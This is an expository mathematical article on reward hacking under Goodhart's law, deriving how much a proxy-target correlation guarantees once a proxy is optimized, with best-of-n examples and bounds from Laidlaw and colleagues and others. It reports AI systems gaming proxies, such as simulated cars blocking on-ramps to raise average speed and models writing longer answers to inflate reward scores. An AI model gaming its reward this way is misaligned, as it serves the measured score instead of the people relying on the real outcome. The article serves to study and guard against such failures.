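# What a correlation between a proxy and a target guarantees when the proxy is optimized

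## What is known about the proxy, and what is being asked?

A proxy is a quantity that people can measure and optimize in place of a target, the quantity they actually want. A traffic planner who wants short commutes may optimize average speed instead. A company that wants helpful answers from a language model cannot have a careful reader check every one, so it trains a second network, a reward model, to predict what such readers would prefer, and optimizes the prediction. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize it. The mathematical question behind the law is how much the agreement between proxy and target before optimization guarantees about the target afterwards, when we know only a few averages describing that agreement, such as a correlation.

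Suppose a company collects ordinary answers from its model, has people rate them carefully, and finds a correlation of 0.9 between the ratings and the reward model's scores. It then has the model write many answers to each question and sends the user the one with the highest score. The company measured the correlation on ordinary answers, but the user sees an answer selected for its high score. The company has to decide what, if anything, it can conclude about that answer from the correlation.

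In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn that even a high correlation does not mean that optimizing the proxy helps, especially when the optimization is strong. Experiments support this warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, which makes the target easy to compute. It tracks the gold score as optimization raises the score of a proxy trained on the gold model's labels. The paper starts from the observation that too much optimization can lower true performance, which researchers had often seen but not carefully measured.

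Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of correlation. They start from a reference policy, the behavior in place before optimization, and call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the target over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower average target value than the reference policy. They examined a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator, a language model with a learned reward, and a small gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the target, and unrestrained optimization drove the target below its starting level. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the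 cars on the ramps stood still.

Laidlaw and colleagues considered two assumptions that would give stronger guarantees than a correlation, but found neither realistic. The first is that optimizing the proxy never makes the target worse, but earlier work had shown that this holds for essentially only a rescaled copy of the target. The second is that the proxy and target differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, but in their environments the gap could be arbitrarily large in some states. A proxy can still correlate with the target despite such gaps, as long as the reference policy rarely reaches those states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation-based definition.

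### What a correlation averages over

An example with five possible answers and invented numbers is enough to define all the quantities involved. The probabilities in the table below form the reference distribution, which is how often the model gives each answer before anyone selects among them.

| Answer | Probability | Proxy score | Target (human rating) | Standardized proxy U | Standardized target V |
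|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 2.17 | −2.19 |

The mean is the average weighted by probability, here 2.54 for the proxy and 2.49 for the target. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, about 1.29 for both, and its square root, 1.14, is the standard deviation. The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' signed distances from their means, 1.165. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, r = 0.904. The last two columns, U and V, are the standardized quantities, obtained by subtracting each quantity's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of U·V is the correlation.

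The mean squared error is the average of (proxy − target)², which is 0.25 for the raw scores. Unlike the correlation, it depends on any constant offset between the two, so a proxy that always reads three points too high has a correlation of 1 with its target but a mean squared error of 9. Once both quantities are standardized, each measure determines the other, because the average of (U − V)² equals 2 − 2r. Variances, covariances and mean squared errors are all second moments, which are averages of squares or of products of two quantities.

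Each of these numbers is an average over the reference distribution, so each outcome is weighted by its probability. Answer E has the best score and the worst rating, but it contributes only 0.01 × 2.17 × (−2.19), or about −0.05, to the correlation. If E were ten times rarer and the spare probability went to A, the correlation would rise to 0.99, but E would still have the top score and a rating of 0. More generally, a mean squared error of ε allows an error as large as √(ε/p) on an outcome of probability p. With ε = 0.25 and p = 0.01, that is 5 points, which is the error on E. Demski and Garrabrant call this pattern extremal Goodhart. The optimizer leaves the range in which the correlation held, and there may be no warning while the optimization is weak.

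The residual, V − rU, is the part of the target left after subtracting r times the proxy. It is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − r², here 0.183. But it still depends on the proxy. In the table, the residual is always −4.15 when the proxy score is 5, the top score. The model gives the answer with this score only once in a hundred times, but that answer accounts for 94% of the residual's variance.

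### Optimization as a change of weights

An optimized policy produces the same outcomes as the reference policy in different proportions. The weight w of an outcome is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Weights are never negative, and their average under the reference distribution is 1. The average of any quantity under the optimized policy equals the reference average of w times that quantity. The average target after optimization is therefore the reference average of w·V, and the proxy gain z is the reference average of w·U. This applies only to policies that never produce outcomes with zero reference probability, since measurements under the reference distribution don't cover those outcomes. For a policy that acts over many steps, the same algebra works with occupancy measures, which give the share of time the policy spends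 in each state-action pair.

Best-of-n is the simplest real procedure of this kind. It draws n outcomes from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy. The probability that all n draws score at or below a given outcome is Fⁿ, where F is the reference probability that a single draw does. To get the probability that best-of-n selects that outcome, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, subtract from Fⁿ the probability that all n draws score strictly lower. For answer D with four draws, this gives 0.99⁴ − 0.74⁴ = 0.661. Dividing by D's reference probability of 0.25 gives its weight, 2.64.

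| Answer | Reference probability | Probability, best-of-4 | Weight, best-of-4 | Probability, best-of-64 | Weight, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.054 | 0.22 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.242 | 0.97 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.661 | 2.64 | 0.526 | 2.10 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.039 | 3.94 | 0.474 | 47.4 |

With four draws, the average proxy score rises from 2.54 to 3.68, a proxy gain of z = 1.00, and the average rating rises almost as much, from 2.49 to 3.48. With 64 draws, the proxy gain reaches 1.70, but E wins nearly half the contests and the average rating drops to 2.10, which is reward hacking by the definition above. In this example, the average rating peaks at seven draws and is below its starting level from 48 draws on. The average proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see nothing wrong.

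Two divergences, both computed from the weights w, measure how far a policy has moved from the reference. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference, though some papers define it as half of this. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log w under the optimized policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Both are zero when the policy matches the reference.

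| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain z | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Change in target, standard deviations | +0.87 | −0.34 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.15 | 22.6 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0.59 | 2.22 |

Between the two columns, the KL divergence nearly quadruples, while the chi-squared divergence grows twentyfold, almost entirely because of the weight of 47 on E. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference by writing each divergence as the average, under the optimized policy, of a function of log w. For large weights, this function grows linearly in log w for KL and exponentially for chi-squared. The chi-squared divergence therefore rises sharply when a policy concentrates on outcomes that the reference policy almost never produced, where a correlation is least informative. Their lower bound on the target also uses the chi-squared divergence.

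### Two standard models of selection

Best-of-n can be analyzed without knowing how a neural network learns, which made it a favorite model of optimization. In April 2022 OpenAI published an analysis by Hilton and Gao in which the reward model is the proxy, the average target is the measure of success, and the KL divergence is the amount of optimization. When the target can be measured on a batch of N samples, their method gives its best-of-n average for every n up to N. For each n, it averages the winner's target value over every subset of n samples. The sample ranked k-th from the bottom on the proxy wins in as many subsets as there are ways to choose the other n − 1 samples from the k − 1 below it. Best-of-n was also useful in practice. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning.

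If no two outcomes tie and no single outcome has appreciable probability, the weight of an outcome under best-of-n is n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F runs evenly from 0 to 1. Integrating gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

chi-squared divergence = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The first grows with the logarithm of n and the second roughly as n/2. OpenAI saw the slow growth of the KL divergence as the main limitation of best-of-n. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the target began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to get that far. OpenAI adds that, for small amounts of optimization, best-of-n makes better use of each nat than reinforcement learning does. Two policies at the same KL divergence can therefore affect the target differently.

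Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers used as an exact identity, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better one every time, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the five answers above, giving 3.17 nats at n = 64 when the true figure is 2.22. The correction matters less for long texts. If no single text has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible when even the most likely text is very improbable.

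Top-fraction selection is cruder and easier to compute with. It keeps only the outcomes whose proxy lies in the top fraction q of the reference distribution and chooses among them at random. The weight is 1/q on everything kept and 0 on the rest, so the KL divergence is log(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a safety proposal called the quantilizer, which selects this way from a distribution that its designer trusts. If the proxy's average error on that distribution is at most c, then the average overestimate after selection is at most c/q, because no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. This bound holds wherever the errors are, but using it requires a trustworthy distribution and a value for c, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that either is easy to get.

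### Bounds from moments alone

The c/q argument goes from a known average to a limit on an unknown one. Mathematicians call the general task a moment problem: given certain averages of an unknown distribution, find which distributions fit them and how large or small some other average can be among those. Its simplest useful result is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. For any quantity Z with mean 0 and variance 1, and any v > 0,

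P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1/(1 + v²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a proof of a few lines. Consider the quadratic

((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))².

For v ≥ 0, the quantity ((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v, so its average is at least the probability that Z ≥ v. Because Z has mean 0 and variance 1, expanding the square gives an average of (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²).

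The proof also shows the worst case. The bound holds with equality only if the quadratic equals 1 whenever Z ≥ v and 0 otherwise, so Z can take only the values v and −1/v. Since Z has mean 0, their probabilities must be 1/(1 + v²) and v²/(1 + v²). For v = 3, Z equals 3 with probability 10% and −1/3 with probability 90%. Because this two-valued distribution attains the bound, nobody can improve the inequality without assuming more about Z. A bound with this property is called sharp, and one that holds for every distribution with the stated moments is called distribution-free.

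Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, so its bound is loose for most distributions found in practice. It allows a probability of up to 10% of exceeding the mean by at least 3 standard deviations, while for a normal distribution the probability is 0.13%. Modest assumptions tighten the bound. Ion and colleagues list sharp bounds at 3 standard deviations of 5.6% if the distribution is symmetric and 4.4% if it has a single peak.

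The two-point distribution can also be read in terms of selection. If Z is the proxy and a policy keeps only the outcomes at v, the policy selects the top fraction q = 1/(1 + v²). This raises the average proxy by v standard deviations, with a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1 = v².

The moment problem grew out of probability theory and mechanics in the second half of the nineteenth century. Chebyshev asked how much a section of a rod can weigh, given the rod's length, total weight, center of gravity and moment of inertia but not its density. In *Sur Deux Théorèmes Relatifs aux Probabilités* (1887), he used averages of powers to bound the probabilities of sums. *Algebraic description of the finite Stieltjes moment problem* (Pozza and Strakoš, 2018) recounts that Chebyshev and Markov wanted limit theorems for probability, while Stieltjes, who first used the term "moment problem" in 1894, came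 to it from continued fractions. Stieltjes took the word "moment" from mechanics, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Moment problem*.

For proxies, the known averages are those of U, V, U², V² and U·V, and the unknown one is the average of w·V, the target after optimization. The company with the 0.9 correlation would first want to know whether the answers it selects are better on average than the ones it started with. In the five-answer example, the correlation is 0.904 throughout, but the target rises with four draws and falls with 64, so any guarantee must involve the amount of selection as well as r. If improvement isn't guaranteed, the company will ask how far the target can fall. Even if the target improves, it may fall well short of what some other policy would have achieved, and this shortfall is called the regret. Against a policy that always returns D, with its rating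 of 4, the regret is 0.52 points for best-of-4 and 1.90 for best-of-64. The limit that can be guaranteed on the regret depends partly on how often the reference policy produces the outcomes that the better policy favors. This is measured by coverage, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the better policy from the reference. For the policy that always returns D, coverage is 4 because D makes up a quarter of ordinary answers; if D made up one answer in a thousand, it would be 1,000.

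## How much improvement in the target does a correlation secure?

A company that has measured a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary answers can calculate limits on the average rating of its selected answers without rating any of them. It needs two more numbers, and neither involves the target. One is the proxy gain z. The other is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, written c from here on. The target gain g, which is the change in the average target measured in the target's standard deviations, then satisfies

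r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²) ≤ g ≤ r·z + √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²).

Suppose selection raises the average reward-model score by one standard deviation (z = 1) and c is 1.5. The lower limit is 0.9 − 0.436 × 1.118 = 0.41, and the upper limit is 1.39. Human ratings of the selected answers therefore average at least 0.41 standard deviations higher than those of ordinary answers. This holds for any joint distribution of proxy and target with a correlation of 0.9, and for any way of finding the policy.

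### Deriving the bound

Write avg[·] for an average under the reference distribution. The average target is 0 before optimization and avg[wV] afterwards, so g = avg[wV]. Because V has mean 0, subtracting 1 from the weight changes nothing:

g = avg[(w − 1)V].

The change in the expected target is the covariance of the weight w and the target V. The expected target rises if the policy favors outcomes where V is high. The problem is to bound this covariance when we know only how w and V each relate to the proxy U.

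Now split the target into a multiple of the proxy and the residual e, so that V = rU + e. The average of wU is the proxy gain, which gives

g = r·z + avg[(w − 1)e].

The term r·z is the gain that a straight-line prediction of the target from the proxy would give. The other term is positive if the policy favors outcomes that are better than this prediction, and negative if it favors outcomes that are worse. The correlation doesn't determine the sign of this term, but it limits its size by fixing the variance of e at 1 − r².

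The limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The absolute value of the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 is c, and that of e is √(1 − r²). The inequality therefore gives g ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²)·c, where the right side is 0.25 in the example. This bound is valid but can be improved, because part of the weight can't affect the residual term.

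To remove that part, split the weight in the same way as the target:

w − 1 = zU + d.

The coefficient is z because avg[(w − 1)U] = z and U has variance 1. The remainder d is uncorrelated with U and has variance c² − z², which can't be negative, so c is at least z. The residual e is also uncorrelated with U, so the zU part of the weight contributes nothing to avg[(w − 1)e], and avg[(w − 1)e] = avg[d·e]. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute value of this average is at most √(c² − z²)·√(1 − r²), which gives both sides of the bound.

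Let κ be the correlation between d and e, which statisticians call the partial correlation of the weight and the target given the proxy. Then the gain is exactly

g = r·z + κ·√(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²),

and the bound follows from the fact that κ lies between −1 and 1. Everything that the correlation r leaves open about the outcome is in κ.

The earlier example of five possible answers, in which the rare answer E has the best score and the worst rating, shows the effect of κ. The correlation is 0.904 in every row of the table, including the last row, which describes a policy that always returns E.

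| Policy | z | c | κ | Lower bound on g | Actual g | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.41 | 2.01 | −0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.89 |
| Best-of-64 | 1.70 | 4.76 | −0.99 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 3.44 |
| Always E | 2.17 | 9.95 | −1.00 | −2.19 | −2.19 | 6.11 |

With four draws, the bound limits the gain to a fairly narrow range. With 64 draws, the range is almost four standard deviations wide, and the actual gain is close to the bottom. Stronger selection moves κ toward −1 here because both the excess weight and the residual end up concentrated on E. The policy that always returns E attains the lower bound exactly.

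### Three vectors and their angles

The bound also has a geometric form, which is easier to remember. Quantities with mean 0 behave like vectors whose lengths are their standard deviations, and the correlation of two quantities is the cosine of the angle between them. U and V have length 1, and w − 1 has length c.

Let A be the angle between the proxy and the target, so that cos A = r. Let B be the angle between the weight and the proxy, so that cos B is their correlation, z/c. The target gain is c times the cosine of the angle between the weight and the target. We know A and B and need this third angle.

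The angle between two directions can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third direction, and it can't be less than the difference. The third angle therefore lies between |A − B| and A + B, which means

c·cos(A + B) ≤ g ≤ c·cos(A − B).

Expanding the cosines gives the formula from the derivation, because sin A = √(1 − r²) and c·sin B = √(c² − z²). In the example with r = 0.9, z = 1 and c = 1.5, A is 25.8° and B is 48.2°. The angle between weight and target can be as large as A + B = 74.0°, so the improvement in the target can be as small as 1.5 × cos 74.0° = 0.41.

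A correlation of 0.9 still leaves a fairly large angle of 26° between the proxy and the target, and even a correlation of 0.99 leaves 8°. If selection departs from the proxy's direction by a large angle B, the two angles can add up to 90°, where the guaranteed gain is zero.

John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) uses the same picture for correlations in general, and adds the law of cosines for triangles on a sphere. If a and b are the two known sides and γ is the angle at which they meet, the third side c′ satisfies

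cos c′ = cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b·cos γ.

This is the exact formula for the target gain in different notation, with cos γ in place of κ. If κ = −1, the three directions lie in one plane, with the proxy between the weight and the target.

### Why positive correlation is not enough

A positive correlation between the proxy and the target doesn't guarantee that optimizing the proxy improves the target. A policy optimized for the proxy gives more weight to outcomes with a high proxy, so the weight correlates positively with the proxy. The target improves only if the weight also correlates positively with the target, and this doesn't follow, because positive correlation isn't transitive.

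Paulos (2010), in *Who's Counting*, gives a baseball example. Players with more triples tend to have more hits, and players with more hits tend to have more home runs, but triples and home runs correlate negatively. Triples depend largely on speed and home runs on power, and a player can get hits with either. A proxy can fail in the same way. A reward model's score may rise when an answer is good, but also when it is merely long or confident, and a policy can then raise the score just by writing longer answers.

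How far transitivity fails depends on the size of the correlations. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out which pairs of correlations guarantee a specified third one, in order to relate variables measured in different studies. *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) gives the full range. If two of the three correlations are a and b, the third differs from a·b by at most √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). The paper derives this from the fact that a correlation matrix never has a negative determinant. Substituting r for a and z/c for b, then multiplying by c, gives the bound on the target gain again.

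The sign of the third correlation is certain only in some cases. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the rule: the two known correlations determine it if their squares add up to more than 1, and otherwise they leave it open. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, the target is therefore certain to improve when

r² + z²/c² > 1.

The bound implies the same condition. Its lower limit is positive when r·z exceeds √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²). Squaring both sides and canceling r²z² gives z² > (1 − r²)c², which is the condition rearranged.

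The terms r² and z²/c² are the shares of variance in the target and in the weights, respectively, that a linear fit on the proxy explains. If they sum to more than 1, the unexplained parts of the target and the weights are too small to cancel the improvement that comes through the proxy. The guarantee therefore requires the proxy to explain more than 19% of the variance in the weights when r = 0.9, and more than 75% when r = 0.5. In the five-answer example, the sum is 1.69 for best-of-4, 1.31 for best-of-16 and 0.95 for best-of-64. By 64 draws, the guarantee no longer holds and the improvement has disappeared.

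*When is correlation transitive* shows that if the two known correlations are equal, both must exceed 1/√2, or about 0.7, to guarantee that the third is positive. That is high by the standards of most fields. The post also proves that if the three vectors point in random directions, apart from having correlations a and b, the third correlation is a·b on average. For selection, this means that the target gains r·z on average, and κ averages 0.

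That average is unreliable for an optimized policy because the result holds only if the leftover part of the weight is unrelated to the leftover part of the target. This assumption fails in cases of extremal Goodhart such as the five-answer example, where r·z for best-of-64 is 1.54 but the actual gain is −0.34.

### The two published theorems

Laidlaw and colleagues published the first guarantee of this kind for correlated proxies. In the notation used here, their theorem is

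g ≥ (1/r)·(z − √(1 − r²)·c).

Their proof uses U − rV, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the target. This part has variance 1 − r², and its average under the optimized policy is z − r·g. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this average is at most √(1 − r²)·c. Solving for g gives the theorem, which we call the 1/r bound.

Liu, Sun and Zheng proved the lower bound c·cos(A + B) derived above, called the angle-sum bound here, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They state it for a target with a standard deviation of 1, so for other targets the bound must be multiplied by the target's standard deviation. They fix a policy and search for the worst target that fits the known moments. The mean and correlation each fix one coordinate of the target, and the variance then confines the remaining coordinates to a sphere. The average target under the policy is a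 linear function of those coordinates, so it has one lowest point on the sphere, and its value there is the bound.

For r = 0.9, z = 1 and c = 1.5, the 1/r bound is (1 − 0.436 × 1.5)/0.9 = 0.38, against 0.41 for the angle-sum bound. For best-of-4 in the five-answer example, the two are 0.60 and 0.75. The angle-sum bound is never the smaller of the two, because

angle-sum bound − 1/r bound = (c·√(1 − r²)/r)·(1 − sin(A + B)),

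and a sine never exceeds 1. To check the formula, write the 1/r bound as c·(cos B − sin A)/cos A, replace B by (A + B) − A, and expand cos B.

The two bounds are nevertheless positive in exactly the same cases. The angle-sum bound is positive when A + B is less than 90°. The 1/r bound is positive when cos B exceeds sin A, which happens when B is less than 90° − A, the same condition. Both bounds are zero when A + B = 90°. The 1/r bound therefore correctly shows whether these three numbers guarantee an improvement, but underestimates how large an improvement they guarantee.

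The loss occurs where Laidlaw and colleagues apply Cauchy–Schwarz to all of w − 1 in their proof. Because U − rV is uncorrelated with V, the part of w − 1 proportional to V contributes nothing. Removing that part replaces c with √(c² − g²), and solving the resulting inequality for g gives the angle-sum bound.

### Why a weak proxy does not give a larger guarantee

A lower correlation increases the factor 1/r in front of the 1/r bound, but it also increases the penalty inside the brackets, so a worse proxy does not secure a larger improvement. The table keeps z = 1 and c = 1.5 and varies only the correlation.

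| Correlation r | Angle-sum bound | 1/r bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | −1.01 | −4.92 |

For fixed z and c, the slope of the 1/r bound as a function of r is (c/√(1 − r²) − z)/r². This is positive because c is at least z, so a higher correlation always gives a higher bound. When the bound's numerator, z − c√(1 − r²), is negative, the factor 1/r lowers the bound further. At r = 0.1 the bound is −4.92, which is useless because Cauchy–Schwarz applied to V alone shows that the target can't fall by more than c, here 1.5, whatever the correlation.

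The bracket could also be positive for a weak proxy if z were close enough to c. Laidlaw and colleagues deal with this case in a lemma. Since z can't exceed c, the 1/r bound can never be larger than

((1 − √(1 − r²))/r)·c.

The factor in front of c is 0.63 at r = 0.9, 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.05 at r = 0.1. For small correlations it is approximately r/2. The paper describes the lower bound as decreasing in r, but this is a slip, because the factor in the lemma increases with r.

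The corresponding ceiling for the angle-sum bound is r·c, which it reaches when z = c. A weak proxy can therefore guarantee a small improvement if the policy's weights increase linearly with it, but the 1/r bound guarantees only about half of that improvement.

### What a positive bound rules out

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking uses the reference policy as its threshold, so a positive lower bound on g rules out reward hacking for the policy in question. They designed the definition to meet two requirements. First, it had to exclude functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the target. Maximizing that function lowers the target, but the definition excludes it by requiring a positive correlation. Second, the definition had to distinguish hacking from mediocrity. If a language model optimized for a proxy writes dull but acceptable answers, most people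 wouldn't say that it had hacked anything. The definition uses the reference policy to make this distinction because a designer whose optimized policy does worse on the target would have been better off keeping the reference policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition under which a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it does worse on the target than the reference policy. The paper describes this definition as less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues. To prove that its repaired reward functions aren't hackable, it shows that a policy optimal for them does at least as well on the target as the reference policy.

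A hackable proxy can still be worth optimizing up to a point, because hackability depends on what happens under full optimization, while the bound applies to each policy separately. The proxy in the five-answer example is hackable, since the policy that maximizes it always returns E, but best-of-4 with the same proxy is provably safe.

A negative bound, on the other hand, doesn't mean that the target will fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves both proxy and target, and yet no policy at all has a positive bound. At r = 0.5 their construction reduces to three equally likely outcomes:

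| Outcome | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

The policy has no choice in the situation that leads to outcome 3, so it can only shift probability between outcomes 1 and 2. If it always picks outcome 1 over outcome 2, the proxy rises by z = 0.41 and the target by g = 0.82. But c is also 0.82, so r² + z²/c² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the angle-sum bound is −0.41. A smaller shift toward outcome 1 reduces z and c in proportion and leaves the sum at 0.5. The target's actual gain equals the upper bound, but the person running this policy cannot tell this from r, z and c alone.

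They also try to show the opposite, that for every r there is an environment in which the bound can be positive. The proof gives half the correct chi-squared divergence for its example, and with the correct value the example works only for r above 0.5. The claim is still true. If the proxy U has a lowest value and the policy can set its weights freely, the policy can choose w = 1 + tU, with t positive but small enough that no weight is negative. Then z and c both equal t, and the target gain is r·t, which is positive for any positive correlation.

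Even where no policy has a positive bound, maximizing the bound does no harm. The reference policy has z = 0 and c = 0, so its bound is 0, and a policy that truly maximizes the bound must have a bound of at least 0. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that optimizing the bound prevents reward hacking whether or not it improves the target.

### Outcomes that the reference never produces

Both theorems are still restricted to outcomes that the reference policy sometimes produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that an outcome with zero probability under that policy does not affect the target's mean, variance or correlation with the proxy, so its target value can be arbitrarily poor.

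Suppose an optimized policy produces such an outcome 1% of the time, and the outcome's target value is 1,000 standard deviations below the mean. That alone lowers the average target value by 10 standard deviations. The company would still have measured a correlation of 0.9, because its sample of ordinary answers could not have contained the outcome.

Outcomes that are possible but very rare lead to nearly the same result, through their effect on c in the bound. An outcome with reference probability p and optimized probability s contributes (s − p)²/p to c². If s is 1% and p is one in a million, the contribution is about 100, and with r = 0.9 and z = 1 the guaranteed gain is no higher than −3.4. If p is one in a hundred million, it is no higher than −43. As p approaches zero with s fixed, the lower bound goes to minus infinity, so the result doesn't change suddenly when a very rare outcome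 becomes impossible.

In practice, very rare outcomes are the more common problem. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some positive probability, so the theorems formally apply to anything it writes. But c can be enormous for a text that the model would almost never have written before optimization. The self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps are a similar case, since human drivers, whose behavior served as the reference, rarely block on-ramps.

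The restriction also applies to good outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if the only way to improve on the reference is to do something it never does, then no policy that meets the theorem's condition can raise the bound above zero. A new kind of answer that is better than anything the model wrote before may get a high score from the reward model, but the correlation is no evidence that the score is right.

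## How much selection does a given correlation allow?

Best-of-n and top-fraction selection only produce outcomes that the reference policy can produce, so the angle-sum bound applies to both. It guarantees an improvement in the target when r² + z²/c² exceeds 1, where z is the proxy gain and c is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For these two procedures, c depends only on how hard one selects, while z also depends on the shape of the proxy's distribution. The company with the 0.9 correlation can therefore calculate in advance how many answers it can draw per question and still have the guarantee. If its reward-model scores follow a normal distribution, the limit is 57 answers.

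### The divergence of each kind of selection

Because the average weight is 1, the chi-squared divergence equals the average of w² minus 1. For top-fraction selection, the average of w² is q·(1/q)² = 1/q, which gives

c² = 1/q − 1.

For best-of-n with a continuous proxy, the weight is n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is an outcome's rank on the proxy as a share between 0 and 1. Its square averages to

∫₀¹ n²·F²ⁿ⁻² dF = n²/(2n − 1),

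and subtracting 1 gives

c² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

For n = 10 the divergence is 4.26, compared with 9 for keeping the top tenth. Best-of-10 selects less strongly because, 35% of the time, none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the best-of-n formula among similar ones for other divergences and shows that, in general, they are upper bounds. The argument expresses every proxy score as a function of a standard continuous variable. When outcomes tie, that function maps several values to the same score, which loses information, and losing information can't increase a divergence. Beirami and colleagues had already found that the KL formula is an upper bound. In the five-answer example with 64 draws, the formula gives 31.3 and the true divergence is 22.6. The formula is safe to use when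 there are ties because, for a given proxy gain, overestimating c only lowers the guaranteed gain.

### The largest gain that n draws can produce

The formula for best-of-n also limits the proxy gain itself. Since z can't exceed c, the expected maximum of n independent draws from any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 satisfies

z ≤ (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

This is a classical result about order statistics, which are the values of a sample sorted by size. It appeared in two articles in the same journal issue, *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* (Gumbel, 1954) and *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David, 1954). Gumbel credits Plackett with an earlier bound on the expected range of a sample, and Moriguti with one on the expected maximum for symmetric distributions. *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (Balakrishnan,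 Buono and Longobardi, 2020) gives both the general and the symmetric bound. For ten draws, the expected maximum is at most 2.06 standard deviations above the mean for any distribution, and at most 1.62 for a symmetric one. For a normal distribution, it is 1.54.

A proxy attains the general bound if it is an increasing linear function of the weights, so that U is proportional to n·Fⁿ⁻¹ − 1. For two draws, U is then uniformly distributed. For ten, most values of U lie slightly below the mean and a few reach up to 4.4 standard deviations above it. With such a proxy, z equals c, so best-of-n with that particular n improves the target if the correlation is positive, however weak.

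The bound assumes independent draws. *Bounds on Expectations of Linear Systematic Statistics Based on Dependent Samples* (Arnold and Groeneveld, 1979) allows any dependence between them. For draws with the same mean and variance, its bound on the expected maximum is √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which for large n is about √2 times the bound for independent draws. When all draws have the same distribution, this larger bound also follows from the weights. An outcome can't be selected more often than it appears among the n draws, so its weight is at most n. The average of w² equals the average of w under the optimized policy, so it is also at most n, and c² is at most n − 1.

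This extreme arises when every batch of n contains exactly one outcome from the top 1/n of the distribution. Best-of-n is then top-fraction selection with q = 1/n. The two-point distribution from Cantelli's inequality attains the bound, with one draw in each batch at √(n − 1) and all others at −1/√(n − 1). A company that makes its model write deliberately varied answers moves partway toward this extreme. It gets a better top score from the same number of draws, but the divergence can also be higher.

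The draws may also come from sources with different means and variances, such as several models. *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics* (Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, 2004) shows how to compute the best possible bound on the expected maximum in that case. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (Papadatos, 2014) solves the corresponding problem for the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws.

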